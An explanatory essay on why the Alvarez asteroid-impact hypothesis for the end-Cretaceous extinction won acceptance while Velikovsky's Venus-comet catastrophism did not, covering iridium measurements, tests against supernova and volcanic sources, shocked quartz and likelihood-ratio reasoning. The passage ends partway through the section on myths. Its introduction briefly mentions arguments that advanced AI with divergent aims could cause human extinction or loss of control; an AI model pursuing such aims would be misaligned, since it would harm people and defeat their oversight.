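# Why the Alvarez impact hypothesis succeeded where Velikovsky's catastrophism failed

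## Two claims that something from space devastated the Earth

In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who had emigrated to the United States, published *Worlds in Collision*. He argued from myths and ancient texts that Venus and Mars had nearly collided with the Earth within the last 3,500 years, devastating it. In 1980 a team at the University of California, Berkeley argued from a thin layer of clay that an asteroid had struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period, the last age of the dinosaurs. Its members were the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. Scientists rejected Velikovsky's hypothesis almost at once and still do. The Alvarez hypothesis also met resistance, but geologists now treat the impact as fact.

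Why the two claims fared so differently is a question about both the history of science and what makes a claim of catastrophe worth believing. The second part matters today because some researchers argue that advanced AI with aims different from ours could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. People have to judge that argument before any outcome can settle it.

### Velikovsky's Venus and Mars

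Velikovsky placed his catastrophes in two periods, about 34 and 26 centuries ago, according to a passage from his book reproduced on velikovsky.info, a reference site devoted to him. In his account, the earlier series began when Jupiter threw off a large body around 1500 BC, which became a comet and passed close to the Earth at about the time of the biblical Exodus. A review of Michael Gordin's history of the affair, published in the London Review of Books, retells the rest of Velikovsky's story. An electrical discharge from the comet parted the Red Sea, iron dust from its tail turned the waters red, and carbohydrates from the tail fed the Israelites in the desert. Fifty-two years later the comet came back, and the Earth stopped turning for a while. The comet eventually settled into a regular orbit as the planet Venus.

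Velikovsky claimed that Venus had meanwhile disturbed Mars, which made several close approaches to the Earth in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. He blamed these approaches for earthquakes, lava flows, tsunamis and the extinction of the mammoth. He thought they also moved the North Pole from Baffin Island to its present position and lengthened the year from 360 days to 365¼. In his account, the planets then settled into their present orbits. He reached these conclusions by reading the myths of distant peoples as distorted memories of the same events.

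No branch of science accepts Velikovsky's story today. According to the London Review of Books, scientists objected to its celestial mechanics, which required nonexistent electromagnetic forces between planets, and to its dates, because they knew of no evidence for such recent upheavals. Later work has made the second objection much stronger. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica, tree rings, Swedish lake clays and hundreds of sediment cores cover the period in question, and even velikovsky.info acknowledges that they contain no sign of a global disaster on the scale he proposed.

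### The Alvarez team's asteroid

In *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction*, published in *Science* on 6 June 1980, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported a sharp rise in the rare metal iridium in deep-sea limestones now exposed in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. The rise occurs exactly at the level where much of the fossil plankton disappears, which geologists call the end-Cretaceous boundary (K–T in older papers, K–Pg in recent ones). The team dated the boundary to 65 million years ago; the date has since been revised to 66 million, according to Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025).

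Alvarez and colleagues inferred that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth. In their account, the impact threw dust into the stratosphere, which blocked the sunlight. Plants and plankton stopped growing, and the animals that depended on them starved. The extinction was one of five great crises in the fossil record, and it was selective. Alvarez and colleagues noted that crocodiles, snakes and mammals survived comparatively well.

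The hypothesis contains two claims, which Luis Alvarez tended to state together. Alvarez's *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts* (a bolide is a large piece of Solar System debris) concludes that a mountain-sized object hit the Earth and caused the extinction of most species then alive. Someone could accept the impact and still doubt that it caused most of the extinctions. The two claims differ in their evidence and in their present standing.

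Specialists no longer dispute that the impact happened. It left a worldwide layer containing iridium, small glassy spherules and quartz grains with fractures that only extreme pressure makes, as *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* summarises. The crater, Chicxulub, lies under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula and is roughly 180 km wide, according to the University of Oregon's *Impacts and Dinosaurs*. Researchers now ask what kind of asteroid it was. A team led by Georgy Makhatadze measured nickel isotopes in boundary clay from Denmark, Spain and Italy and compared them with a large collection of meteorites. The best match was a CO chondrite, a carbon-bearing type of meteorite with relatively little water and sulfur. The Institut de physique du globe de Paris' *A new isotopic clue reveals the origin of the asteroid* (2026), which announced the result, calls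 the extraterrestrial origin "firmly established".

### How much the volcanoes contributed

Volcanic eruptions are a serious alternative to the impact as the main cause of the extinction. Around the same time, enormous eruptions were covering much of India with the lava now called the Deccan Traps. This explanation deserves attention because large volcanic provinces have been responsible for most of the mass extinctions of the past 540 million years, according to *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*. Eruptions could also plausibly kill by changing the climate. Their carbon dioxide warms the planet and their sulfur cools it, and *Metamorphic sulfur release as a driver of sustained cooling and mass extinction* raises the possibility that swings between warming and cooling do more damage than a steady change in either direction.

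In *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025) dated the effects of the Deccan eruptions by counting orbital cycles in sediment cores from the Atlantic and Pacific. The ratio of two osmium isotopes in seawater drops when fresh basalt weathers into the ocean, and they found two such drops, at 66.49 and 66.28 million years ago. The deep sea warmed by at most 1°C with the first and by 3 to 4°C with the second. The second warming peaked 66.19 million years ago, and the deep sea then cooled slowly, returning to its earlier temperature just before the boundary. So the largest climatic effect they could tie to the Deccan eruptions had mostly gone by the time the species disappeared.

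That does not rule out some role for the volcanoes. The same records show that the ocean's carbon chemistry began to shift again about 66.07 million years ago, when some sulfur-rich lavas erupted, and the researchers think these eruptions stressed ecosystems at least locally. *Did avian-like pulmonary anatomy increase the susceptibility of dinosaurs to fungal diseases?* cites recent evidence of a fungal bloom during Deccan volcanism before the impact, which may mean that life was already under some stress.

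The case that the impact triggered the marine extinction is strong. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as "overwhelming" and try to explain why some plankton died out and others did not. They built a global ocean model with 112 types of plankton, of which 99 survived under normal Late Cretaceous conditions. They then simulated the impact by reducing sunlight and adding a pulse of carbon dioxide and a fall of nutrient-bearing dust. The surface ocean cooled from 26.4°C to 12.3°C within three years, and 78% of the plankton types died out. The losses roughly matched the pattern in the fossil record, with planktic foraminifera (single-celled animals with chalky shells) hit hardest.

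Running the causes separately in the model showed that carbon dioxide alone had almost no effect. Keeping the water warm saved few types, but keeping the light on saved most of them outside the high latitudes. In the model, then, darkness was the main cause of extinction, much as the Alvarez team had proposed in 1980.

The model reproduces the fossil pattern only if larger organisms die out at higher thresholds of total mass. It leaves out the direct effect of acid water on shells, and it covers plankton but not dinosaurs. It simulates the disturbances of an impact, so the experiment shows that an impact could have produced the pattern, but it does not compare that explanation with volcanism. The timing of the Deccan warming does more to distinguish between the two.

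Researchers are still studying how the impact killed life on land. *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours* (Riddle, 2026) describes a proposal that debris began heating the atmosphere within minutes and that fine dust trapped the heat. This is compatible with a long darkness afterwards. The nickel result is also relevant because a dry asteroid would have brought little sulfur of its own, so more of the climate-changing gas would have had to come from the rocks it struck. The impact is certain and was very probably the main cause of the extinction, but researchers are still working out exactly how it killed and how far volcanism had weakened life beforehand.

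### Catastrophism and uniformitarianism

Both hypotheses belong to catastrophism, the view that sudden, violent events have shaped the Earth and its life. The traditional opposing view is uniformitarianism, which holds that geologists should explain the Earth's past by processes seen at work today. In practice, many geologists took this to mean slow processes. Times Higher Education's review of Gordin's *The Pseudoscience Wars* describes the uniformitarianism that Velikovsky rejected as a commitment to "incremental change over aeons".

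Uniformitarianism can be read as a rule of method, which is to use known causes to explain the past, or as a claim that nothing very fast or very large ever happened, which could be false. The Alvarez hypothesis contradicted only the claim about the past. It followed the rule of method, because asteroids cross the Earth's orbit now, craters exist, and an impact requires no new law of nature. Velikovsky's account violated both, because nobody has observed a giant planet ejecting a smaller one or a comet turning into a planet.

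Catastrophism is therefore not unscientific in itself. According to the London Review of Books, Velikovsky invoked no divine intervention and offered his theory as an account of natural objects and forces. A sudden event can leave traces, just as slow erosion can, and a hypothesis about either can imply dates and conflict with measurements. The merit of a catastrophist hypothesis depends on the particular event it proposes.

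### Stove's four theses and the claim of vindication

After 1980 some of Velikovsky's defenders said that the Alvarez result had vindicated him. He had told a hostile profession that bodies from space had devastated the Earth, and now a Nobel laureate was saying so in *Science*.

The best tool for testing this comes from one of Velikovsky's admirers. David Stove was a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney who thought Velikovsky the century's most important thinker on human and terrestrial affairs, as velikovsky.info's *David Stove* records. Stove separated Velikovsky's position into four theses of increasing strength:

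1. Sudden catastrophes have shaped the Earth.
2. Some of these catastrophes had extraterrestrial causes.
3. Some extraterrestrial catastrophes happened in historical times.
4. One of the bodies responsible was Venus, then a comet.

Anyone who accepts a thesis in this list must also accept the weaker ones above it, but accepting a weaker thesis does not require accepting a stronger one. Velikovsky's thesis about the comet Venus can therefore be no more probable than the thesis that extraterrestrial catastrophes happened in historical times, which can be no more probable than the thesis that they happened at any time.

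The end-Cretaceous impact shows that a body from space once devastated the Earth. It does not show that one did so while people were alive to record it, and it has no bearing on the origin of Venus. A person can also believe that comets did harm in historical times without believing that Venus was once a comet, which was roughly the position of the astronomers Victor Clube and Bill Napier, with whom Stove argued in print in 1984.

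The gap in dates weakens the vindication claim in another way. Velikovsky relied on the memory of mankind, but no humans were alive 66 million years ago to witness the impact and pass it down in myths. Even if the Alvarez team is entirely right, that does not support his method. Velikovsky also had the wrong kind of object in mind. In *Worlds in Collision* he dismissed the asteroids that cross the Earth's path as "mere rocks, a few kilometres in diameter" and worried about planets instead.

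Velikovsky's defenders are partly right about the weaker theses. Any geologist who dismissed all sudden catastrophes in 1950 was wrong, and Velikovsky was right that the Earth's past had been less safe than the textbooks implied. But the main objections to his book concerned planetary motion and the lack of evidence for recent disasters, and the Alvarez result did not resolve either of them. It is also doubtful that he made scientists more receptive to catastrophism. velikovsky.info mentions the suggestion that the controversy helped to revive the subject, but it also reports that the astronomer David Morrison found several scientists, including Walter Alvarez, who believed the affair had held it back.

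Stove showed how easily the two claims can be confused. In a 1967 talk, he described what would follow for the study of religion and history if "anything remotely like Velikovsky's theory" were true. An asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is, in a loose sense, remotely like Velikovsky's theory, but it has none of those consequences because they require catastrophes that people saw.

### Five features, and how to measure evidence

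The two hypotheses differed in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say which difference decided their fate. Five are worth separating.

- The evidence offered. The Alvarez team had a physical trace, meaning a material remnant of the event that anyone with the right instruments can measure again. Velikovsky relied chiefly on a concordance of myths, the inference that similar stories from distant peoples record the same event.
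- The mechanism, or chain of causes said to lead from the proposed event to what people observe.
- Physical consistency: whether the hypothesis agrees with established laws and with the energy, mass and time available.
- Risky predictions. A prediction is risky if its author fixes it before knowing the result and if the result would be unlikely were the hypothesis false.
- The proponents' standing, that is, the reputation, training and position that give them a hearing among scientists.

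Comparing evidence as unlike as clay and legend requires a common measure. The likelihood ratio provides one. For a hypothesis H and a finding E,

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false).

A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't help decide. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the hypothesis after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Suppose someone puts the odds on a hypothesis at 1 to 100 and then learns of a finding 20 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. The hypothesis is still more likely false than true, but it is now a serious possibility.

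For the vindication claim, let H be the hypothesis that Venus passed the Earth as a comet in 1500 BC, and E the discovery that an asteroid struck at the end of the Cretaceous. An impact 66 million years ago is about as probable whether or not H is true, so the ratio is close to 1. A defender might answer that the discovery made extraterrestrial catastrophes in general credible, and that H describes one. This gives H some support, but only a limited amount. If H does not make the ancient impact likelier than other extraterrestrial catastrophes would, the discovery can multiply the probability of H by at most 1 ÷ P(extraterrestrial catastrophes), using the probability from before the discovery. A sceptic who in 1979 gave extraterrestrial catastrophes one chance in ten, and H one in a billion, could raise H to one in a hundred million at most.

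The five features affect this calculation in different ways. Physical traces and matching myths are findings, and the weight of each depends mainly on how easily something other than the proposed event could have produced it. A risky prediction that comes true has a high ratio because it would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false. Mechanism and physical consistency mostly affect the odds before any findings are considered. A hypothesis that conflicts with the conservation of energy starts with odds so low that even a large ratio leaves it improbable. Standing is harder to place because it is some evidence of whether the proponents measured and reasoned carefully, but it also affects whether anyone else checks their claims.

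## The iridium layer as physical evidence

The Berkeley team began by asking how long a layer of clay had taken to form, a smaller question than what killed the dinosaurs. Walter Alvarez had been working near Gubbio in Italy, where limestones that settled on a deep sea floor are now exposed in the Apennines. A bed of clay about 1 cm thick separates the last limestone of the Cretaceous from the first of the Tertiary, the period that followed. Below the clay, the rock is full of the shells of foraminifera, some of them a millimetre across. These stop at the clay, and the species that appears just above it is too small to see with a hand lens. The extinction could have been slow if the clay took thousands of years to settle, but it must have been sudden if the clay took only a year or two.

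### A clock made of cosmic dust

Luis Alvarez proposed timing the clay with iridium, as the Berkeley laboratory's own LBL News Magazine (1979) reported while the work was under way. Dust from meteorites falls on the Earth all the time, and it carries iridium. If the dust brings r grams of iridium to each square centimetre of sea floor every year, and the clay holds s grams per square centimetre, then the clay took

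t = s ÷ r

years to form. This works only if the dust falls at a steady rate and brings nearly all the iridium. Luis Alvarez found out afterwards that the idea was 25 years old and that other researchers had already put it into practice.

Iridium is a good marker of meteoritic material because the Earth's crust has so little of it. The young Earth had the same mixture of elements as the asteroids. When it heated up, molten iron sank to form the core, carrying with it iridium and other metals that dissolve readily in iron. Smaller bodies that never formed a core kept their iridium. The crust holds less than 0.1 parts per billion (ppb) of iridium, while carbonaceous chondrites, a primitive type of meteorite, hold about 500 ppb. Even a small amount of meteoritic material therefore clearly raises the iridium level in a sediment.

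Asaro and Michel measured these traces by neutron activation analysis. They put a sample in a nuclear reactor, where some of its atoms absorb neutrons and become radioactive. As those atoms decay, they emit gamma rays, whose energies identify the element and whose number gives the amount. Iridium suits this method because it absorbs slow neutrons very readily and some of its gamma rays do not overlap with those of other elements. Even so, for one typical reading of 5.5 ppb, the chemists waited 40 days after irradiation and then counted gamma rays for 16 hours.

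For most of the iridium measurements, the Alvarez team dissolved the calcium carbonate in dilute nitric acid and analysed the residue, which was mainly clay. They were therefore comparing the clay in the boundary layer with the small amount of clay in the limestone above and below it.

### Thirty times the normal level

Alvarez and colleagues measured 28 elements in their first 12 samples, which came from two sites near Gubbio. Twenty-seven of the elements rose and fell in much the same way, and none of these as much as doubled relative to the average, but iridium increased about 30-fold. With further samples, the team found that iridium stayed near 0.3 ppb through some 350 metres of Cretaceous limestone, jumped to 9.1 ppb in the red upper part of the clay, and fell back to normal within a metre above it.

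The 30-fold figure depends on the acid treatment, which removed carbonate from the samples. Luis Alvarez later reported a 300-fold rise at the same place, after the team stopped removing the carbonate. The two figures are consistent because the limestone is only about 5% clay and its carbonate dilutes the background iridium much more than it dilutes the peak.

An anomaly in one Italian valley might have had a local cause. If other deposits had lacked the iridium, Luis Alvarez told LBL News Magazine, "we would have a hard time convincing anyone, including ourselves." The team turned to Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen, where the sediments had formed in much shallower water than those in Italy. Iridium there rose about 160-fold. At Woodside Creek in New Zealand, on the other side of the world, the boundary clay held about 20 times as much as the neighbouring limestones.

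Asaro, Michel and colleagues (1980) acknowledged in *Results of a Dating Attempt* that they had not managed to determine how long the clay took to settle, which was their original question. Their method required iridium to arrive at a steady rate, and apparently it had not.

### Sources on the Earth

Ordinary crust contains too little iridium to have produced a worldwide layer with several parts per billion. Crustal material would also have added other elements, and Alvarez and colleagues calculated that all 27 of them should then have increased far more than they did. If the source resembled a carbonaceous chondrite, only nickel should have increased more than they observed. They suggested that the missing nickel had dissolved in seawater. They proposed this explanation after finding the discrepancy, but the expected rise in nickel was small, so their argument depends little on it.

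Rocks of the upper mantle, the layer beneath the crust, contain more iridium than the crust but less than 20 parts per billion (ppb). The Danish clay contained 65 ppb after the team corrected for its carbonate content. Some nickel and chromium ores contain hundreds or thousands of ppb of iridium, but the clay has too little nickel and chromium for such ores to be the source, unless seawater deposited the iridium there and the other metals elsewhere. The same separation would have had to happen all over the world.

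To test whether clay layers generally collect iridium, the team analysed two other clay seams at Gubbio, 0.85 and 1.73 metres below the boundary, and detected no iridium in either. Their detection limits were 0.24 and 0.5 ppb, so a concentration close to the boundary's would have been obvious.

A more serious possibility was that a sudden change in ocean chemistry had made dissolved iridium drop to the bottom all at once. The team measured filtered seawater off California and found less than 4 × 10⁻¹³ grams of iridium per gram of water. They assumed the ancient Danish sea was less than 100 metres deep, so the water above each square centimetre of its floor held at most 4 × 10⁻⁹ grams. A 1 cm thickness of the Danish clay held about 72 × 10⁻⁹ grams over the same area, nearly 20 times as much. A sea that had just lost its iridium should also have left unusually little in the next layer up, and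 the team saw no such dip. The weakness of the argument is that it uses measurements of modern seawater to estimate how much iridium the sea held 66 million years ago.

The iridium could also have become concentrated without any extra arriving, if dust had fallen at its normal rate while nearly everything else stopped settling. Michel told LBL News Magazine that this seemed unlikely because the magnetic reversals in the rock showed no significant slowdown. By a rough calculation, the clay in the layer would have taken about 5,000 years to settle at the usual rate, but about 150,000 years to collect 30 times the usual iridium from ordinary dust. The magnetic zone containing the boundary lasted only about half a million years, so nearly a third of that time would have had to fit into a centimetre of rock.

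Alvarez and colleagues added that currents of exactly the right speed would have had to remove clay but leave the iridium-bearing particles. This would have had to happen in both Italy and Denmark at the time of the extinctions, and at no other time the team had sampled. They called the idea too contrived, but wrote that they could not "definitely rule out" either slowed sedimentation or extraction from seawater.

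Later work tested a related possibility, that the normal fall of cosmic dust had temporarily increased. Sujoy Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured helium-3, a light form of helium that cosmic dust carries to the sea floor. SpaceNews reports that they found a steady concentration in the Italian limestone up to the time of the impact and concluded that the rate of dustfall had not changed across the boundary. Helium-3 could therefore be used to measure how long the sediment took to build up, as Luis Alvarez had wanted to do with iridium. The steady rate also counted against a swarm of dusty comets.

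### The supernova test

Iridium from space could have come from a nearby supernova, or exploding star, rather than an asteroid. Many scientists at the time suspected that radiation from a supernova had killed the dinosaurs. The amount of iridium at Gubbio implied an explosion only about a tenth of a light year away, and the probability of one that close in the past 100 million years is about one in a billion. The team tested the idea despite those odds because a test was possible.

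Supernovae produce heavy elements, including plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years. Any plutonium-244 the Earth had when it formed has decayed to an undetectable trace. But a supernova at the end of the Cretaceous should have delivered about one atom of it for every thousand of iridium, and about half of those atoms would remain today. Finding plutonium-244 in the clay would have been very strong evidence for a supernova.

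Asaro and Michel chemically extracted any plutonium from 25- and 50-gram batches of clay. They then irradiated the extract to turn any plutonium-244 into plutonium-245, which they could identify by its gamma rays. They added a known amount of another plutonium isotope to measure how much survived the chemistry, and tested the method by spiking one sample with about 20 trillionths of a gram of plutonium-244. They found a clear signal in the spiked sample and none in the clay alone. The method would have detected a tenth of the amount that a supernova should have left.

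Alvarez and colleagues did not regard the plutonium result as absolutely conclusive, because the sea might have separated plutonium from iridium. Their other test avoided that problem by measuring the ratio of two iridium isotopes. Seawater chemistry can separate one element from another, but it has almost no effect on the ratio of two isotopes of such a heavy metal. Natural iridium is about 37% iridium-191 and 63% iridium-193, and this ratio should be the same throughout the Solar System. A particular supernova might produce a ratio that differs by as much as a factor of 2.

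The ratio in the boundary clay differed from that of ordinary iridium by 0.03%, with an uncertainty of 0.65%. The team concluded that any real difference was no more than 1.5%. If a supernova's ratio were equally likely to fall anywhere within a factor of 2 of the normal one, it would land within 1.5% of normal about one time in fifty, while iridium from the Solar System would almost always do so. The finding therefore favours a Solar System source by a likelihood ratio of roughly 50 to 1, in addition to the long odds against so close a supernova. Asaro and colleagues pointed out that it also counted against Napier and Clube's proposal that the colliding bodies had come from interstellar space.

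### Arguing by elimination

Once supernovae were ruled out, the team needed a source inside the Solar System. Luis Alvarez recalled, on Asaro's authority, that he had come up with a new theory once or twice a week for six weeks and rejected each one himself. Asaro and colleagues listed three conditions for a theory. The proposed event had to be able to deposit the iridium and cause the extinctions, and it had to be likely to happen in the time available. Only the impact of an asteroid about 10 km across met all three.

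The condition about extinctions assumes that a single event produced both the iridium and the deaths. Luis Alvarez supported this assumption by pointing out that the large foraminifera are about equally common through a kilometre of rock and then vanish within a millimetre of the clay. He put the odds against coincidence at a million to one in a January 1987 report and at 30,000 to one in the version that *Physics Today* printed that July. Either figure makes coincidence hard to believe, but the calculation links the extinction only to the clay. A sudden change in ocean chemistry might also have killed plankton and laid down an odd layer of clay. The case for an impact still depended on excluding other sources of iridium, and nobody could be sure that the team had thought of them all.

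Alvarez and colleagues expected an asteroid to throw up about 60 times its own mass of crust, which would dilute meteoritic iridium from 500 ppb to about 8 ppb. This is close to the Italian figure but far below the Danish figure of 65 ppb. They could not explain the Danish excess, or why the Danish clay had so little of some other trace elements. They also reported a fossil finding that seemed to contradict any sudden cause. The last dinosaurs in New Mexico appeared to lie in a later magnetic zone than the plankton extinction at Gubbio. The team answered that further work would show this mismatch to be an error.

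The Danish excess became less troubling, though it was not fully explained. By 1987 Luis Alvarez was describing the boundary clay as equivalent to one part meteorite and ten parts crust, which would give about 45 ppb of iridium. But that ratio came from the composition of the clay, so it does not independently confirm the Danish figure. Walter Alvarez suspected that the debris had spread unevenly, as a dense fluid breaks into fingers when it sinks through a lighter one, but nobody had tested the idea by then. It did become clear that iridium concentrations vary greatly from site to site.

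### Iridium on land

Every early sample had come from the sea floor, so seawater remained a possible source of the iridium. In September 1980 Asaro and colleagues still had not found an iridium anomaly in rocks laid down on land. They wrote that if the theory was right, the anomaly should occur wherever the boundary was intact.

A group led by Carl Orth of Los Alamos found the iridium layer the next year in the Raton Basin of New Mexico, in rocks that had formed in a freshwater swamp. *An iridium abundance anomaly at the palynological Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary* (1981) reported up to 5 ppb of iridium, over a background of 0.004 to 0.02 ppb. The iridium lay at the base of a coal bed, at the level where several kinds of Cretaceous pollen disappear. The Berkeley team had been unable to exclude two other explanations: that the iridium had fallen out of seawater, and that marine currents had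 swept away the clay. The swamp deposit ruled out the first as an account of the whole layer and made the second less plausible, since marine currents could not have operated there.

*Iridium anomaly at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary in the Raton Basin* (Orth, Gilmore and Knight) later described a peak of 5.6 ppb over a background of about 0.01 ppb, and numerous similar sites around the basin's eastern edge. *Iridium abundance measurements across the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (Orth and Gilmore, 1982) reported a much smaller spike in the San Juan Basin, also in New Mexico, at about seven times the local background. This spike came with high cobalt and manganese, and Orth and Gilmore attributed it to ordinary chemical enrichment in the ground. So a modest rise in iridium does not need an impact to explain it, but the rise in the Raton Basin was more than 500-fold.

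An iridium spike at the level of a great extinction would mean little if such spikes were common, and a sceptic could object that the researchers had measured iridium mostly where they hoped to find it. Frank Kyte and John Wasson addressed this with a core from a part of the Pacific where sediment builds up extremely slowly. Luis Alvarez reports that their measurements covered the period from 67 to 33 million years ago and showed only one obvious spike, at the end-Cretaceous boundary. With only one spike in 34 million years, its position at the extinction level is much harder to attribute to chance.

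### Could volcanoes have supplied the iridium?

Volcanoes were the main alternative source of iridium that the 1980 paper had not properly ruled out. Alvarez and colleagues had dismissed mantle rock in a sentence because it contained too little iridium. But volcanic emissions need not contain iridium in the same proportion as the rock beneath the volcano. Geochemists later found enhanced iridium in fine airborne particles from Kilauea in Hawaii, which suggested that eruption gases could concentrate the metal. The Deccan eruptions had occurred at about the right time. They would also have lasted a long time, which might explain why iridium stays high in the first limestone beds above the clay at Gubbio, although burrowing animals and currents could also have spread dust from a single fall into those beds.

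Some of the chemical evidence against a source in the crust is much less useful against a volcano. The geochemist Karl Turekian proposed testing the clay's osmium, because the ratio of osmium-187 to osmium-186 is about 1 in meteorites and between 13 and 30 in crustal rocks. He expected to show that the clay came from the Earth, but according to Luis Alvarez, he and J. M. Luck found that the osmium was certainly not from the crust and was consistent with a meteorite. However, osmium from fresh basalt, such as the Deccan lavas, also has a low ratio, so the test excluded old continental crust but not molten rock from the mantle.

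The proportions of the metals had a similar limitation. Asaro and colleagues found 2.24 times as much platinum as iridium in the Danish clay, compared with 1.98 times in carbonaceous chondrites, and gold also matched well. Another chemist, R. Ganapathy, had measured a platinum-to-iridium ratio of only 0.40 in the same layer, although he too concluded that it contained meteoritic material. Asaro and colleagues noted that one nodule of rock that may represent the mantle had nearly the same ratio as a meteorite. Kilauea's particles were a poorer match. Luis Alvarez, who had a stake in the impact hypothesis, quoted the discoverers of the iridium in them as saying that such particles could not account for the other iron-loving metals in the boundary clay, apart from gold. He added that volcanic ash layers in limestone often contain less iridium than the limestone around them.

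The size of some particles was another problem. The boundary clay contains spherules, which formed as droplets of molten rock and are as big as sand grains. Smaller particles can stay in the air for months, but Luis Alvarez argued that wind could not carry grains this large around the world. Debris from a large impact could travel that far because it would rise above the atmosphere and fall back.

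Quartz grains were the strongest evidence against the volcanic explanation. Bruce Bohor of the US Geological Survey and colleagues examined a thin claystone from eastern Montana that had formed on land and contained the iridium anomaly. Their paper *Mineralogic evidence for an impact event at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary* (1984) describes quartz grains from the claystone crossed by flat planes that followed specific directions in the crystal. The grains also bent light less than normal quartz and gave smeared X-ray patterns. All of these features are signs of a violent shock wave. According to Luis Alvarez, geologists had previously seen such quartz only near known impact craters and the sites of underground nuclear explosions.

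Critics suggested that the Montana grains might have eroded out of an older crater nearby. That became hard to defend when researchers found the same kind of quartz at the boundary in Europe, the North Pacific and New Zealand. Other critics noted that quartz from a huge eruption at Toba, in Sumatra, also contains parallel planes. But only about one Toba grain in a hundred had them, and always in a single set, whereas most shocked grains from the boundary have several sets that cross. *The Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary Interval, Raton Basin, Colorado and New Mexico* (Izett, 1988) reports shock damage in about 30% of the mineral grains in the Raton Basin's impact layer and argues against a volcanic origin.

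Shocked quartz distinguished an impact from volcanism better than any further measurement of iridium could have. A volcano might release iridium, so finding more of it would not have settled the matter. Quartz with several crossing sets of planes is expected after an impact and very improbable after an eruption, so finding it strongly favors an impact. Luis Alvarez recalled telling an old friend, who had published a strong criticism of the impact theory, about Bohor's discovery of the shocked quartz. The friend conceded at once that volcanoes could not have made such grains.

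Edward Anders, Wendy Wolbach and Roy Lewis also found soot in the clay and inferred that a large part of the world's plant life had burned. The soot is weaker evidence, because it cannot show what started the fires and because their estimate assumes that the clay settled in about a year. If the clay took several thousand years to settle, ordinary fires could have supplied much more of the soot.

### Iridium inside the crater

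Researchers had found the iridium layer at sites all over the world, but even after geologists identified the Chicxulub crater, they had no clear enrichment of similar size from the crater. In principle, someone could accept a large crater in Mexico and an extraterrestrial layer in Italy and still doubt that the same event had produced both.

In 2016 an international expedition drilled into the ring of hills buried within the crater. Four independent laboratories measured the core, and Goderis, Sato and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure*. Iridium reached about 1 ppb across roughly 5 cm of sediment, compared with about 0.04 ppb in typical continental crust. The enriched band lay just above material that tsunamis and sloshing waves had washed into the crater, and just below the first ordinary limestone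 of the new period. The researchers estimated that the iridium-rich dust settled within a few decades of the impact.

They also had to rule out a misleading signal lower in the core, where they found high levels of nickel, osmium and rhenium but only a little extra iridium. They attributed these levels to hot water moving through the crater and depositing sulfide minerals. In the upper band, by contrast, the iron-loving metals occurred together in roughly the proportions found in meteorites.

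The iridium peak in the crater is lower than at Gubbio, where modern measurements range from 4.9 to 8.0 ppb, or at Caravaca in Spain, where the range is 16.6 to 56 ppb. Goderis and colleagues explain this by the large volume of sediment that poured into the crater after the impact and diluted the dust. Researchers have now found the boundary clay at more than 350 sites. Geologists formally define the end of the Cretaceous by its iridium layer, so the match between the iridium and the boundary is now partly a matter of definition. In 1980, however, geologists located the boundary by its fossils, and the iridium turned up at the same level.

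## Myths and ancient texts as evidence

Velikovsky's case rested mainly on agreement among myths. In *Cultural Amnesia*, a 1974 lecture, he traced one of his first clues to Charles Étienne Brasseur de Bourbourg, a nineteenth-century French missionary who wrote about ancient Mexico. Brasseur reported traditions in which mountains moved, the ocean rose like a wall and fiery bodies fought in the sky. Velikovsky found it strange that a clergyman had not recognised these events from the Bible.

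The argument he built on such parallels has four steps:

1. Distant peoples tell similar stories about great disasters.
2. Borrowing, shared psychology, chance and ordinary local disasters do not explain the similarity.
3. The stories therefore record the same event, which all these peoples witnessed.
4. Where the stories seem to have different dates, the dates are wrong and historians can realign them.

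Old texts can be good evidence. In *Broca's Brain* (1979), the astronomer Carl Sagan, Velikovsky's best-known critic, pointed to Troy and Masada, where archaeologists confirmed what ancient writers had described. Sagan called Velikovsky's collection of legends "stunning" and thought that if even a fifth of the parallels were real, they needed an explanation. People who knew the cultures were less impressed. Sagan remembered a professor of Semitic studies who dismissed the ancient scholarship as nonsense but liked the astronomy, roughly the opposite of Sagan's own reaction.

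### From the plagues of Egypt to a comet

In the Book of Exodus, the Nile turns to blood. Velikovsky read this as a report of something people had seen, with their own explanation added. He did not think Moses had caused any of it. In *Afterword*, his 1976 reply to Sagan, he quoted his own remark that nobody can divide a sea with a staff, and complained that scientists dismissed the event because they could not believe in the miracle. His distinction between an event and its explanation is reasonable, since people can remember a flood even if they misunderstand its cause.

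Velikovsky then looked for a physical cause of each plague. He attributed the red water to the comet's dust and took the hail to be meteorites because he found it described as hot. The death of the first-born was harder to explain, since no natural disaster kills only eldest sons, so he proposed that the text had originally meant the "chosen". Sagan suspected that Velikovsky was retranslating the Bible where it conflicted with his hypothesis.

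*Worlds in Collision* compares the red Nile with a Quiché Maya manuscript in which rivers turn to blood, and with Finnish and Siberian traditions of a reddened world. Velikovsky's most striking parallel was the Ipuwer papyrus, an Egyptian text now in Leiden that contains a long lament over a country in chaos. The river is blood, fire has consumed gates and walls, and slave women wear gold and lapis lazuli. He concluded that Ipuwer had lived through the plagues and described them from the Egyptian side.

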